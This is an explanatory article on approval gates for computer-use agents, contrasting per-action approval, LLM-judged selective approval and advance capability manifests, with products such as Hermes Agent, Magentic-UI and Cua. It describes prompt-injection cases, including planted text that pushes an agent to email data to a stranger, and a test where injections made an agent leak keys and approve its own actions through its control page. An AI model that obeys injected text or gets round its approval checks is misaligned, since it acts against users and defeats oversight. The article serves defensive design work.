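# Per-action approval gates for computer-use agents and the coverage of mutating operations

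## How a computer-use agent acts and where an approval can stop it

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a graphical desktop by reading the screen and sending clicks, keystrokes and drags. Because it uses the same windows and buttons as a person, it can operate programs that have no interface for other software. In its developer guide as of late November 2026, OpenAI recommended the technique for filling in forms, testing how users move through a program, and completing tasks inside an application.

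An approval gate is a check that runs before one of the agent's actions takes effect and returns allow, ask or deny. Designers disagree about when to require approval. Some want a person to approve every action that changes something, others only actions with serious consequences, and some would rather set limits before the agent starts and then leave it alone.

Approvals matter because agents misread screens and can click the wrong button. They also matter because of prompt injection, which is text in a page, file or image that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. OpenAI warns developers that page content can influence the model. *Computer Use*, Nous Research's documentation for a program called Hermes Agent, lists among its safeguards an order to the model not to obey instructions it finds in screenshots.

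### The action cycle

Besides the model there are two pieces of software at work. The driver captures the screen and delivers clicks and keystrokes to the operating system. The harness sits between the driver and the model, receives the model's proposed actions and decides whether and how to run them. One cycle goes like this:

1. The driver captures the screen.
2. The harness passes the capture to the model, and the model returns a proposed action, such as a left click at a given point.
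3. The harness checks the proposal.
4. The driver carries out the action.
5. The driver captures the screen again, and the harness sends the new picture to the model as the result.

Until the end of step 3, the click is only a line of structured text and nothing on the desktop has changed, so a gate can still prevent any effect. Once the driver delivers the click, the application receives it as if a person had pressed the button, and a gate can only stop later actions. A later action can sometimes undo the damage, but it cannot unsend an email.

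An approval can also become outdated if the screen changes between the check and the click. OpenAI publishes a sample program in which an agent opens the pickup details on a mock parcel page. The program's check allows only screenshots and plain left clicks inside the box of one particular control. It runs before the action and again at the moment of clicking, because the page may have changed in between. If the control has moved, the click fails with an error. The delay is tiny in this sample, but it can last minutes when the harness has to wait for a person to answer. By then, a dialog may have appeared on top of a window that looked harmless when the harness requested approval.

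A single proposal can contain several actions. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write a short script, which the developer's software runs in an isolated browser or desktop. One script can combine several clicks with loops and conditions. A gate placed before the script runs applies to the whole script, so a reviewer who approves it allows every click in it, including those that depend on what the script finds as it runs. Holding each click for separate approval would require a check inside the environment that runs the script, and OpenAI leaves it to the developer to apply permission rules there.

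### What the agent can ask for

A computer-use agent has a small set of actions. "Capture" takes a picture of the screen or of one window, often with each control numbered so that the model can identify a button without guessing its coordinates. It can also read the accessibility tree, the structured description of a window's controls that operating systems provide for screen readers and similar aids. "List apps" returns the running applications. The remaining operations send input: "click", "type" for text, "key" for a key or key combination, "drag", "scroll", and "focus", which directs input to a chosen application. OpenAI's sample driver has separate entries for double clicks, pointer movement and waiting.

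The capture and list apps operations are read-only, meant to observe without changing the state of any application, file or account. The other operations are mutating, which means they change state or can do so. The line between the two can be hard to draw, because the same click may open a menu or empty a folder. Read-only operations can also expose data. OpenAI notes that its software sends screenshots and page text to the company, so a gate that holds only mutating operations lets whatever is on the screen leave the machine without approval.

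### Allow, ask and deny

"Allow" lets the action run immediately, and "deny" refuses it, usually with a message to the model so that it can try something else. "Ask" suspends the action until a person answers. Some gates don't use all three. For example, the check in OpenAI's parcel sample returns only yes or no, without involving a person.

When a person approves an action, the harness may store the approval as a grant to avoid repeated prompts. A grant can be valid once, for the current session, or permanently. Its scope matters as much as its duration. A session grant for all clicks lets the agent control most of the desktop until the session ends, which is much more access than a permanent grant for one button in one program.

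Products also request approval at different levels. OpenClaw, another agent program, lets users set a rule for each capability on Windows (Shivam, 2026, *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*). For example, a user can always allow location access but require approval for each screen capture. Screen capture is a read-only operation, and many per-action gates don't require approval for those.

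### A worked example: searching the mail

In Nous Research's example of the cycle, a user asks Hermes Agent to find the latest email from Stripe, a payments company, and summarise what the company wants. The agent plans five steps. The right-hand column of the table shows which steps need approval if the user has stored no grants. It follows the November 2026 documentation, which requires approval for click, type, drag, scroll, key and focus.

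| Step | What the agent does | Would a per-action gate stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Captures the Mail window with its controls numbered | No |
| 2 | Clicks the search field | Yes |
| 3 | Types a search for messages from Stripe | Yes |
| 4 | Presses Return and captures the result | Yes, at the key press |
| 5 | Clicks the top result, reads the message and summarises it | Yes, at the click; reading and summarising pass |

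A task most people would call reading their mail therefore produces four requests for approval. None of the four actions sends, deletes or edits a message, though opening one will normally mark it as read. Session grants reduce the requests to three because Hermes records grants by type of action, so the approval in step 2 also covers the click in step 5, and would cover a click on "Delete" too.

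The errand also runs in the background. The agent doesn't move the user's pointer or bring the mail window to the front, so a user busy in another program may have only the approval request to show them what the agent is doing.

### How the agent was started

"Ask" works only when a person can answer. The same agent can have several launch modes. A person may start it in an interactive terminal or a desktop app, where a dialog can appear, or talk to it through a messaging service, where the harness can send buttons. It may also run as a scheduled job, as a single command inside a larger script, or behind an API server that other programs call. Some launch modes produce a headless run, which has no screen or channel on which a person could answer.

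In a headless run, no one can answer an "ask", so the harness must either refuse the action (failing closed) or allow it (failing open). It is easier to overlook that some launch modes never load the gate, so every action runs. A gate is armed when it is active in the current process and able to stop an action. This depends on how the process started, so a settings file that describes the gate does not prove that it is armed.

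### Permissions in the operating system

The permissions a user grants when installing such an agent on a Mac are separate from the approval gate, though users may confuse the two. Before Hermes Agent can act on macOS, the user must turn on Accessibility, which lets a program control other programs, and Screen Recording, which lets it see them. The user grants both to the driver, under the driver's own name. macOS then allows that driver's clicks as a class, without checking whether a particular click is wise or whether anyone approved it.

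Full Disk Access works the same way for files. Apple intended it for backup software, and it lets an application access all files on the computer, including Mail, Messages and Safari data. An application cannot give itself this access through code, so the user has to grant it in the system settings. As Shivam points out, the permission determines what an application can reach, but not whether an AI model should be able to use that access to delete a file or send an email.

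According to Nous Research, the driver needs no permission at installation on Windows, and on Linux it needs only a display it can connect to. Windows does prevent a program with ordinary rights from clicking in a window that belongs to an administrator's process, but the driver may still report the click as successful. Microsoft is also developing separate accounts for agents, which start with few rights and receive access to resources that the user names. These restrictions also limit where an agent can act, but within those limits it can press any button it finds.

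### Apple's changes of November 2026

Apple has begun to narrow its permissions, citing AI agents as a reason. In early October 2026, it told developers that some were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed users' files, mail, messages and browsing history without the users' full understanding, and that such access would in future require "very explicit user action". No Film School's *Here’s Why Apple is Issuing a Warning* reproduces the full notice. The notice came shortly after a dispute over Meta's desktop agent, Muse, though Apple did not name the case. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* reports that a columnist, Jason Aten, found that Muse could read his messages although he believed he had refused permission, and that Meta replied that he must have granted it.

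In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (2026), the Mac developer Michael Tsai objected that Full Disk Access is all or nothing. His spam filter needs access to the user's mail, but the permission also gives it access to the user's messages and browsing history. He also complained that users can't see afterwards what an application did with its access. Asking for consent more emphatically at the start would not fix either problem.

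The details followed on 16 November, the date that MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026) gives for Apple's second notice, which accompanied the second beta of macOS 27.3. In macOS 27.2 a single switch, "Device Control and Data Access", let an application send email, edit contacts, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other application, according to the account that Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quotes. This is the permission that Apple called Accessibility for years. Apple's notice, in the passages that Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, reproduces, lists four changes:

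- two settings, "System & App Protection Override" and "Accessibility", replace the single switch;
- users grant permission by selecting the requesting application from a list;
- users can make an application ask every time it requires access;
- an indicator appears while one application controls another through the override.

Users can also choose which applications an automation tool may control, for example Mail but not Messages. They can still grant Full Disk Access, but they see a stronger warning screen first. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that the changes apply only to new requests, so an agent that already had broad access keeps it.

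Choosing which applications an agent can control helps because an agent without access to Messages cannot send a message by clicking there, whatever a web page has told it to do. The option to ask every time brings macOS closer to a per-action gate, but the user still approves access to an application. Someone who lets an agent into Mail has not yet seen the email it will write. Apple's instructions, on a support page Tsai also quotes, are to "confirm each action that the app will be able to take". These "actions" are broad powers, such as controlling the Mac, its apps and its settings, and the user confirms them before the application has done anything.

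Developers who tried the beta criticized it. Tsai could not match the notice to the screens he saw. He found no list of requesting applications, and the Accessibility pane still described a power to control other apps as if the program were the user. *macOS 27.3*, on the German site ifun.de, reports that Wojciech Kulik counted nine clicks to grant the override and argued that the warnings confuse the rights a user is granting with the harm their misuse might cause. For instance, the permission does not by itself open protected files. Peter Steinberger complained that he could not leave an agent to work unattended even on his machine that had no data to protect.

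Apple responded to some of this in the third beta. The button for adding an application now shows applications that recently requested access, according to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*, but Apple also removed some flags that testers had used to turn off parts of the new protections. The beta reached developers on 30 November (Levytam, 2026) and public testers on 1 December (MacRumors, *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available*, 2026). The final version had not appeared by then. Press reports expected it later in December, and its screens may still differ from those that Tsai and Kulik criticised.

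## The case for approving every state-changing action

With Apple's new controls, a user approves access to whole applications. The strictest advocates of approval gates want a person to see and allow every click, keystroke, drag and piece of typed text before the driver delivers it, while captures and other read-only operations run freely. They accept that this slows the agent down because they don't trust software to predict which clicks will cause harm.

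### Why the effect of a click is hard to predict

When an agent sends an email through an API, the harness receives a named operation such as "send", along with the recipient and the text. A rule can hold "send" for approval and let "search" through. When the agent uses a desktop, the harness receives only a left click at a certain point. AgentLair (2026), a company that offers an approval gate for such agents, points out that the click that sends an email could also have submitted a form, confirmed a payment or deleted a file, depending on what was on the screen.

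The harness can often look up the control's label, but a button marked "OK" or "Continue" means little without the dialog around it. Some programs provide few labels or none. Nous Research mentions some newer Windows apps and a few Mac programs that draw their own controls, such as Logic and Final Cut. In those programs the agent may have to click by coordinates.

After a click, an agent may still not know whether it worked. Hermes Agent's driver reports each input as confirmed, unverifiable, or a suspected "no-op", which almost certainly did nothing. After an unverifiable result, Nous Research instructs the model to check the screen again before retrying, because the first attempt may have worked. An agent that skips this check could submit the same order twice. If every action needs approval, the user has a chance to stop the second click.

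An unnecessary approval request takes a few seconds to answer, while a missing one can let through a mistake that takes far longer to fix or, like a mistakenly sent email, can't be undone. Suppose that answering a request takes ten seconds and fixing a wrong click takes an hour. Asking every time then saves time overall if the user catches more than one wrong click per 360 requests. If the fix takes ten hours, the threshold falls to one in 3,600. These figures are illustrative, and a wrong click counts as caught only if the user notices it and refuses the request.

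A gate that holds all input for approval only has to distinguish actions such as clicks from screen captures, which it can do from the type of the proposed action. It doesn't have to estimate harm, and this helps against prompt injection. A malicious page may persuade the agent to click, and may also mislead a second model that rates the risk, but it can't make a click look like a capture. Hermes Agent's instructions forbid the model to click permission dialogs, password prompts or payment screens, and tell it to stop and ask instead. If the model misreads the screen or disregards the instruction, a gate on every click still applies.

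The person who receives the request may not know what the click will do either, but they know what they wanted and can look at the screen. Someone who asked for a summary of an email will notice a request to press "Send", even if they know little about the mail program. This works only if the request is detailed enough and the person reads it, and frequent requests can make them less attentive.

### How Hermes Agent's gate works

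According to Nous Research, desktop actions go through the same gate as dangerous shell commands. The steps below follow the November 2026 documentation, but the order of the checks comes from a June copy of the source code on GitCode and may have changed.

1. The model proposes an action. If the action is typed text or a key combination, Hermes compares it with a list of forbidden patterns. A match returns an error to the model, and the user receives no request.
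2. Captures, waiting and listing applications run immediately.
3. For click, type, drag, scroll, key and focus_app, Hermes looks for a stored grant.
4. If no grant covers the action, the approval mode determines whether a second model assesses it first or the request goes straight to the user.
5. A user who receives a request can allow the action once, for the session or always, or deny it.
6. If the user doesn't answer within 300 seconds, Hermes denies the action. In a headless run it refuses by default.

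The June code also held double, right and middle clicks for approval, as well as set_value, which changes a menu or slider without opening it. It used a list of actions that need approval, so a developer who adds a new kind of input must remember to add it to the list. Listing only the exceptions would be safer for a rule meant to cover everything.

Hermes records the type of action a grant covers and whether the grant is for background or foreground use. Foreground input briefly raises the window, which can disturb someone who is typing elsewhere, so a grant for background clicks doesn't cover foreground ones. Hermes doesn't record the application, so if a user grants clicks in Mail, the grant also covers clicks in a banking program.

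Grants were broader still in the June code. Choosing "always" for one type of action allowed all types for the rest of the session, so a user who chose it for scrolling also approved typing. The keys documented in November limit a grant to one type.

Users can also find it hard to withdraw a permanent grant. Hermes reads its list of permanent grants at start-up, so if a user removes an entry during a session, the approval remains active until Hermes restarts or next writes to the list. Nous Research's *Security* advises users to restart if they removed an entry for safety reasons.

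Hermes has hard blocks on certain key combinations and text. The forbidden key combinations empty the Trash, force a deletion, lock the screen or log the user out. The forbidden text includes shell commands that download and run a script, delete files with administrator rights, or start a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until the computer stalls. In the June code, a grant could not lift these blocks because Hermes checked them first.

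Hard blocks catch only particular keys and phrases, not clicks, so an agent can still empty the Trash by choosing a menu item. A gate that holds every click for approval would give the user a chance to refuse.

### Smart and manual modes

Hermes users must change a setting to see every request. The default approval mode has been "smart" since the release of 20 July 2026, according to *Release History*, an unofficial changelog. In this mode, a second language model approves low-risk requests, denies clearly dangerous ones and passes uncertain cases to the user. Each approval applies only to that request. In "manual" mode, the user decides each time, unless a stored grant already covers the action. A third setting, "off", removes the approval prompts.

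Nous Research explains these modes in terms of shell commands, and its example of a low-risk command prints the word "hello". But desktop actions go through the same gate, and the company tells users who want to confirm every action to choose manual mode. So in smart mode, the second model can allow clicks and keystrokes that the user never sees. A user in manual mode would receive the four approval requests in the mail example, but there may be fewer in smart mode.

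It is less clear which desktop actions the second model would consider low-risk, or whether it sees the screen when it decides. A short shell command usually shows what it will do, whereas "click element 14" does not. Smart mode therefore relies on the kind of forecast that the strict view tries to avoid. Nous Research also limits its trust in this forecast. In another mode, Hermes restricts the agent to the tools and applications listed in a file called a capability manifest. The user must review the manifest before launch, and the second model's assessment can't replace that review.

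Vellum, which makes a desktop assistant, documented a stricter default in August 2026. It requires approval for each action unless the user creates a trust rule with the "Allow" button, and it describes no second model that answers for the user. It also limits a session to 50 actions, which caps the number of requests. Vellum does not specify how much a trust rule covers. A rule for all clicks would work much like a session grant in Hermes.

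Other gates require approval for fewer kinds of input. *Tool Approval*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its model-testing software, gives an example in which a person must approve key presses and clicks, but typed text is approved automatically.

### What an approval request should show

A person can judge an action only if the approval request describes it clearly. In the June copy of Hermes on GitCode, a click on a numbered control produced a summary such as "click element #14". The summary didn't identify the application or the control, although the harness normally had both from its last capture. For typed text, the summary showed the first 60 characters but not the field the text would go into. A user asked to approve a long email would have seen little more than the greeting. Nous Research may have improved the summary since then.

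*Safety*, from the software company DevRev, describes a fuller approval request for tool calls in the company's own agent. The user sees the proposed call with its arguments, a short description, and the rule that would allow such calls in future. The user can approve the call once or for the rest of the chat.

A request for a desktop action needs at least the following details. The examples come from an imagined reply to an email.

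| Detail | Too vague | Clear enough to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Target application | None given | Mail, in a reply to Dana Ortiz |
| Element | Element 14 | The "Send" button |
| Text to be typed | The first 60 characters | The full text and the field it will go into |
| Length of the grant | "Session" | All background clicks, in any application, until this session ends |

The last row matters because a user may think they are approving one button when the grant covers every button on the desktop. A request to press a key should also name the field or button that will receive it, because Return may start a new line in a message or confirm a dialog.

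The description must also be accurate when the user answers. Hermes links each element number to the capture it came from and refuses a click if a newer capture has replaced that one. Nous Research describes this protection for numbered elements, but a click by coordinates doesn't use an element number, so its approval can still become outdated.

### The cost of asking every time

Suppose an agent fills in an expense form in manual mode. The task takes 20 background actions: ten clicks, six text entries, two key presses and two scrolls. The screen captures in between need no approval. The number of approval requests depends on which grant the user chooses.

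| The user's choice | Requests | Actions that run without a request |
|---|---|---|
| Once, for every action | 20 | 0 |
| For the session, at the first action of each type | 4 | 16 |
| Always, with all four types stored from an earlier task | 0 | 20 |

If one background click has no effect and the agent repeats it in the foreground, the first row rises to 21 requests and the second to five.

Only the first row fully satisfies the strict view. At ten seconds per answer, the 20 requests take three minutes and 20 seconds. The interruption may bother users more than the delay, because requests arrive throughout the task and keep them from doing other work for long. If a user leaves for more than five minutes, the pending request expires. Hermes then instructs the model not to retry the action on its own in that turn, so the user has to ask for it in a new message.

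Session grants reduce the waiting time to 40 seconds, but they remove the most important check. The first click in the task probably selects a text field, and one of the last submits the form. If the user approves clicks for the session at the first request, the agent can press "Submit" without further approval.

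## The case for approving only consequential actions

In the expense-form example, a gate that asks only about consequential actions would let the agent select fields, fill them in and scroll without interruption, then stop at "Submit". The user would answer one request instead of 20, and could still correct the finished form on the screen. The email errand, which produced four requests under the strict rule, would produce none, because the agent only searches and reads.

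Supporters of this view point out that most clicks only move through an interface. They open a menu, switch a tab or put the cursor in a field, and another click reverses them. Asking about each one wastes the user's attention on questions with obvious answers. That attention is better saved for purchases, messages, deletions and disclosures of private data, where a mistake costs money, reaches other people or can't be undone. The drawback is that software has to decide which clicks matter.

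### From Operator to OpenAI's current guidance

OpenAI took this approach with Operator, a browser agent it released in January 2025. According to *Introducing Operator*, the agent was to ask for approval before completing any significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email. It also handed control to the user for passwords and payment details, and declined some tasks, including banking transactions. The *Operator System Card* adds deleting calendar events to the actions that need confirmation. It gives the example of an agent buying the wrong pair of shoes, which would annoy the user but do little lasting harm. OpenAI considered buying and selling stocks too risky and barred the agent from helping with it.

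OpenAI also tested Operator on 100 sample tasks, and Sherwood News reports that the agent made a consequential mistake 13% of the time. It emailed the wrong person, removed email labels in bulk, ordered the wrong food and set the wrong date for a reminder to take medication. OpenAI said its mitigations cut the rate by about 90%, which would leave one or two mistakes per 100 tasks, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the confirmations. The medication reminder is an awkward case for selective approval because it isn't a purchase, a message, a deletion or a disclosure, so a gate built around those four categories would have let it through.

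OpenAI trained the Operator model to decide when to ask the user. Early users and reviewers complained about both unnecessary requests and missing ones. Futurism argued that confirmations undermine the idea of an agent that acts on the user's behalf, and quoted a user who was annoyed that Operator hadn't asked for help when it clearly needed it.

By late November 2026, OpenAI had expanded the rule into three levels, in guidance for developers who build their own computer-use agents.

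| What the agent must do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hand over to the user | The last step of a password change; getting past a browser security warning or a paywall |
| Ask immediately before the action | Deleting data; sending or posting something; confirming a payment; installing new software; changing who can access an account |
| Go ahead if the user's original request explicitly allowed it, and otherwise ask | Logging in to a site the user asked to visit; uploading, moving or renaming files; accepting a browser permission prompt |

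Some of these rules are looser than Operator's. Operator made the user type the password, while an agent following the current guidance may log in with details the user has provided. Operator declined banking transactions, but the guidance allows financial transactions with confirmation. The two aren't fully comparable, since Operator was a finished consumer product and developers can add stricter rules to the guidance.

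OpenAI also tells developers that the agent should do as much safe work as it can, then stop right before the risky step, explain the action and its risk, and ask for approval. The agent may combine several imminent, well-defined actions in one request, but not vague future ones. For example, an OpenAI demonstration program fills in a fictional reservation and requests approval before submitting it.

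Sensitive data is an exception to the rule of asking late. OpenAI counts typing such data into a form as sending it, so the agent needs consent before typing it. If the expense form asked for a bank account number, the user might receive two requests, one before the agent enters the number and one at "Submit". The agent also needs consent before opening a web address that contains private data.

Developers are supposed to enforce all this in their own software as well as in the instructions to the model. But OpenAI's lists describe consequences, so developers still need a way to tell whether a particular click will send a message.

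### How Magentic-UI's action guard works

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes one solution. The system is a Microsoft research prototype in which a lead agent directs others that browse the web, write code and handle files. The user approves a plan at the start, and each proposed action then passes through a two-stage "action guard".

The first stage uses a label the developer attached to each type of action. Actions labelled "always irreversible", such as uploading a file, go to the user for approval. Those labelled "never irreversible", such as scrolling, run immediately. Clicking a button is labelled "maybe irreversible" because the effect depends on the button. These actions go to the second stage, where a language model acts as a judge.

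The judge receives a description of the proposed action and the history of the task. Its instructions tell it to require approval for anything irreversible, potentially harmful or impactful, and give it four questions to consider:

- Could the action have real-world consequences for the user's safety or security?
- Could it cause changes that are irreversible or complicated to undo?
- Does it affect the integrity of data, privacy or the state of the system in a significant way?
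- Could it have an impact on other users or outside parties?

A single "yes" is enough to require approval. Reversibility is therefore only one part of the test, and an action that exposes private data needs approval even if the user could delete the data afterwards. The instructions also include examples on both sides:

| Needs approval | Doesn't need approval |
|---|---|
| Clicking a button that submits a form, sends an email or makes a purchase | Clicking a button that only changes the focus in the interface |
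| Typing information that may be sensitive | Entering a search query that isn't sensitive |
| Writing code that creates unapproved files or leaks details of the system | Writing harmless code, or creating or opening files |
| Opening a file that seems malicious | |

The judge is meant to require approval when unsure. It answers only "yes" or "no", so users aren't told why it stopped a click. It also gives no confidence level, so developers who want more caution have no threshold to adjust and must reword the judge's instructions. Users who don't trust its decisions can set Magentic-UI to ask before every action.

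The examples are clear for the email errand. The judge should let the agent click the search field and type the payments company's name, but stop it from clicking "Send". The examples are less clear about files, because creating a file appears on both sides of the table. The judge has to infer from the task history whether the user approved it.

Designers can still disagree about which actions need approval. For example, Magentic-UI always asks the user about uploads, while OpenAI's guidance allows them without a further request if the user's original instruction covered them.

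### What the Magentic-UI researchers tested

Mozannar and colleagues first ran Magentic-UI on standard benchmarks without a person. They set the action guard to approve everything in those runs, so the scores don't measure how well the guard works or how much it slows the agent down.

In another test of Magentic-UI, a second language model played the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. When this simulated user had extra information about the tasks, Magentic-UI's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks, though it also relied on the simulated user for the final answer in 18%. This suggests that occasional human input can be valuable, but the simulated user helped with plans and answers, and the test did not measure its judgement about risky clicks.

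Twelve people then tried the system in one-hour sessions, each supervising three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a spreadsheet, and comparing the prices of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Six of them thought the agent didn't need approval to put an item in a shopping cart, which they considered low risk. Two found the number of approval requests about right, and two preferred more than were strictly necessary. Four specifically wanted approvals for high-risk actions such as payments. Preferences varied even in this small group, so a single default is likely to annoy some users and worry others.

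Four participants wanted a third option besides approving or rejecting an action, mainly so that they could change the plan. The safeguards made three participants more comfortable leaving the agent to work in the background. A selective gate is meant to make this possible, but the user may then not be watching when the gate misses something.

The researchers tested security with 24 scenarios, including direct requests for private files, deceptive websites and prompt injections. None succeeded against the default configuration. In 15 scenarios the agent made a new plan and waited for the user to approve it, and in three it asked permission before trying to read a private file. The reported interventions were therefore more often plan approvals than the judge's verdicts on single actions. In another scenario the agent printed the system's environment variables, settings that often contain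 secret keys, and the researchers mention no approval request. This did no damage because the agent ran in an isolated environment with no sensitive keys.

The researchers repeated the test on a development version with the safeguards disabled. The deceptive websites still failed, but some prompt injections led the agent to leak private keys and to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. The default version prevents this self-approval by blocking the agent's access to that page. The comparison shows that the safeguards matter as a group, but not how much the action guard contributes, because the isolation and the separate browser also protect the user.

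Mozannar and colleagues don't report how often the judge lets a harmful action through or stops a harmless one. Measuring this would have required a set of actions that people had already labelled as harmful or harmless. They also didn't check whether the judge follows its rule for doubtful cases. The agent worked mainly in a browser, and the researchers say it struggles with general computer use, so the results may not carry over to desktop programs. They ran the evaluations in April and May 2025, and a newer model might judge better.

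### Other ways to draw the line

Lava's desktop agent lets users choose how often it asks for approval. As of July 2026, its default "Normal" mode pauses before the agent sends a message, deletes data, makes a payment or shares something externally. "Careful" mode pauses before every write, and "Auto" mode never pauses. The agent acts through connectors to the user's online services, which should make its actions easier to classify than clicks.

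Lava's approval card summarizes the proposed action, but Lava warns that the summary comes from the agent's own understanding of the task, which can be wrong. A gate can therefore pause an action that needs review and still mislead the reviewer. Lava also advises users to break up tasks that affect many records or people, because a misunderstanding would do more damage in those tasks.

PegasusAI Studio is a web service through which scientists use AI coding agents to build and run large computations, called workflows, on shared machines. It decides which actions need approval partly by where they take place. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it works by itself but needs confirmation for some actions. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

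At the default level, the agent can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without approval. It always needs approval to write anywhere else in the user's home folder, because changing its own configuration could alter its permissions. It also needs approval every time it submits a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

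In one case study, an agent repaired a failed attempt to reproduce the famous image of the M87 black hole. It found that three of the four required software packages were missing, rebuilt them with the user's approval and resubmitted the work. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure. The user had typed only two messages in the chat.

Software can apply rules like these without predicting harm, because a file has a location and "submit workflow" is a named operation. But the rules are crude. An agent could overwrite good data in the user's data folder without requesting approval, because the folder is in the permitted area. The rules also don't transfer easily to a computer-use agent, whose clicks may have neither a file location nor a reliable name.

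Thareja and colleagues haven't moved any type of action to autopilot. They first want evidence that the agent can perform that type of action reliably without correction, and they now ask users whether the agent's suggestion fixed a failed run. They had no answers to analyse at the time of writing, and most users so far have been the developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software.

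### When the gate wrongly decides that an action is harmless

When a selective gate wrongly classifies a click as harmless, the user sees no approval request. They don't know there was a decision to make, and may find out only when a parcel arrives or someone replies to a message. For example, clicking "Continue" may look like navigation but commit the user to a paid extra because a box was left ticked.

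Supporters reply that doubtful cases go to the person, as they do in Magentic-UI and under OpenAI's guidance when permission is unclear. This helps if the judge flags uncertainty about what a button does, but not if it is confident and wrong. An attacker may be able to cause such an error, because the judge's input includes the task history, which may contain text from a malicious page.

Developers can require approval for every instance of the most dangerous operations instead of letting the judge decide, as PegasusAI Studio does with submissions. But for a computer-use agent, the dangerous operation is often an ordinary click, and requiring approval for every click would largely restore the strict gate.

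Which gate stops more wrong actions depends on three rates. Let *m* be the share of harmful actions that the selective gate misses. Let *r* be the share that users refuse when they receive only a few requests, and *s* the share they refuse when they have to approve everything. The selective gate stops more harm if

(1 − *m*) × *r* > *s*.

Suppose that a selective gate misses 5% of harmful actions and that users refuse 80% of those it shows them. It then stops 76% of all harmful actions. A strict gate does better only if users refuse more than 76% of harmful actions even when a single form produces 20 requests. If people review the twentieth request as carefully as they would a single one, they refuse the same share under both gates. The strict gate is then safer whenever the selective gate misses any harmful actions, and the selective gate's only advantage is that it saves time.

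## The case for setting limits in advance instead of asking each time

Both gates described so far need someone at the computer to read each request as it arrives. Under the third view, a user or an administrator decides before the agent starts which applications, folders and websites it may use, and sometimes sets a time limit. The agent then works inside those limits without asking, and the software refuses anything outside them.

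### Why decide before the work begins

People asked to approve an action in the middle of a task see only one click and usually want to get back to what they were doing. If they set limits before the task starts, they can consider the whole task, allow only the programs it needs, and ask a colleague to check the list. They can also test the limits by trying a few actions that should fail.

Limits of this kind rely on facts that software can check. Magentic-UI's judge must predict what a click will do, whereas a limit on applications only requires the driver to check which application's window will receive the click. A malicious page may convince the agent to open the user's banking program, but the limit still blocks it because the program isn't on the list of allowed applications.

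Setting limits in advance also lets agents work unattended. An agent that processes invoices at three in the morning has no one to ask for approval, so a strict gate would either stop it at the first click or let it do anything. With limits set the evening before, the agent can finish its ordinary work but cannot open the payroll system.

Limits can also save time on repeated tasks. If the expense form is due every week, answering 20 requests at ten seconds each time takes almost three hours a year. A careful list of limits that takes half an hour to write can be reused each week, but the user gives up the chance to check the form just before the agent presses "Submit".

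### Cua Driver's three permission modes

Cua is an open-source project that makes a driver for macOS, Windows and Linux, which other companies' agents can use. Cua's *Set permissions* described three modes in late October 2026:

| Mode | Intended for | What happens to a click |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (the default) | People running an agent on their own machine | It runs without a prompt, in any window |
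| Bounded | Unattended agents and products that embed the driver | It runs if a capability manifest covers it, and otherwise fails |
| Unrestricted | Disposable or fully trusted machines | It runs, and Cua's approval checks are off |

Cua's standard mode allows clicks, typing, scrolling and dragging as a class, so the agent can press "Submit" and "Send" without asking. It restricts a few specific actions instead. The agent can't attach to a logged-in browser profile unless the user allowed this at launch or the program that embeds the driver allows it. Cua also won't trigger an operating system permission prompt or end a program that the driver didn't start.

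The browser boundary covers only a direct connection between the driver and the browser. An agent in standard mode can still type into any window, including an open, logged-in browser.

Cua never shows its own approval dialog. If an operation needs a grant that no one has given, the driver returns an error to the agent. A company that embeds the driver can add its own check at these boundaries, and that check could involve a person.

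The user must supply two separate settings to select unrestricted mode, so a single mistyped option doesn't remove the checks. Cua warns that this mode gives no protection against prompt injection. The agent can't change the mode because the driver reads it at start-up. The driver then sends every call through the same authorization check.

An administrator and a user can each add a policy file that restricts the tools further. These files can also restrict what goes into a call, for example by capping typed text at 500 characters. A call must pass both files, and no layer can allow something that another layer has refused.

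Cua added most of this recently. Cua's *Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) lists policy files as a new feature, and Cua's *Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) adds enforcement of grants for desktop input, file transfers and consequential actions. By September, Cua recommended standard mode for a first tutorial with a calculator and told users to consider bounded mode for real work.

### A manifest for an overnight job

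Consider an agent that spends the night turning a folder of documents into reports, using one text editor. A manifest for this job, adapted from an example in Cua's documentation, would contain the following:

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Tools | Start and end a session, open an application, read a window, click, type, press a key, close an application |
| Applications | One editor, identified by its exact location on the disk, which the agent may close only if the driver opened it |
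| Files | Read from the input folder; write to the output folder |
| Full display | Off, so the agent can't capture the whole screen or click by screen coordinates |
| Time | Ends after eight hours, or after 30 minutes without activity |

Bounded mode requires both time limits. The user confirms the manifest with a separate option when starting the driver.

During the night, the agent proposes clicking the editor's "Save" button. Clicking is an allowed tool and the editor is an allowed application, so the click runs without an approval request.

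Later, the agent reads a document containing a planted instruction to email the figures to a stranger. The agent follows it and tries to click in a mail program that the user left open. The manifest allows clicking but doesn't list the mail program, so the driver returns the error "bounded_resource_outside_manifest" and the program never receives the click.

The manifest can also block harmless actions. If it omits scrolling by mistake, an agent that tries to scroll through a long report in the editor gets the error "permission_denied". With no one there to correct the list, the job may fail. Cua therefore advises users to test a manifest before an unattended run, with calls that should succeed and calls that should fail.

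The file rules also need some care, because Cua checks the driver's calls but not the editor's own access to the disk. An agent could probably still use the editor's "Save as" dialog to write to a folder outside the list, unless the operating system prevents it.

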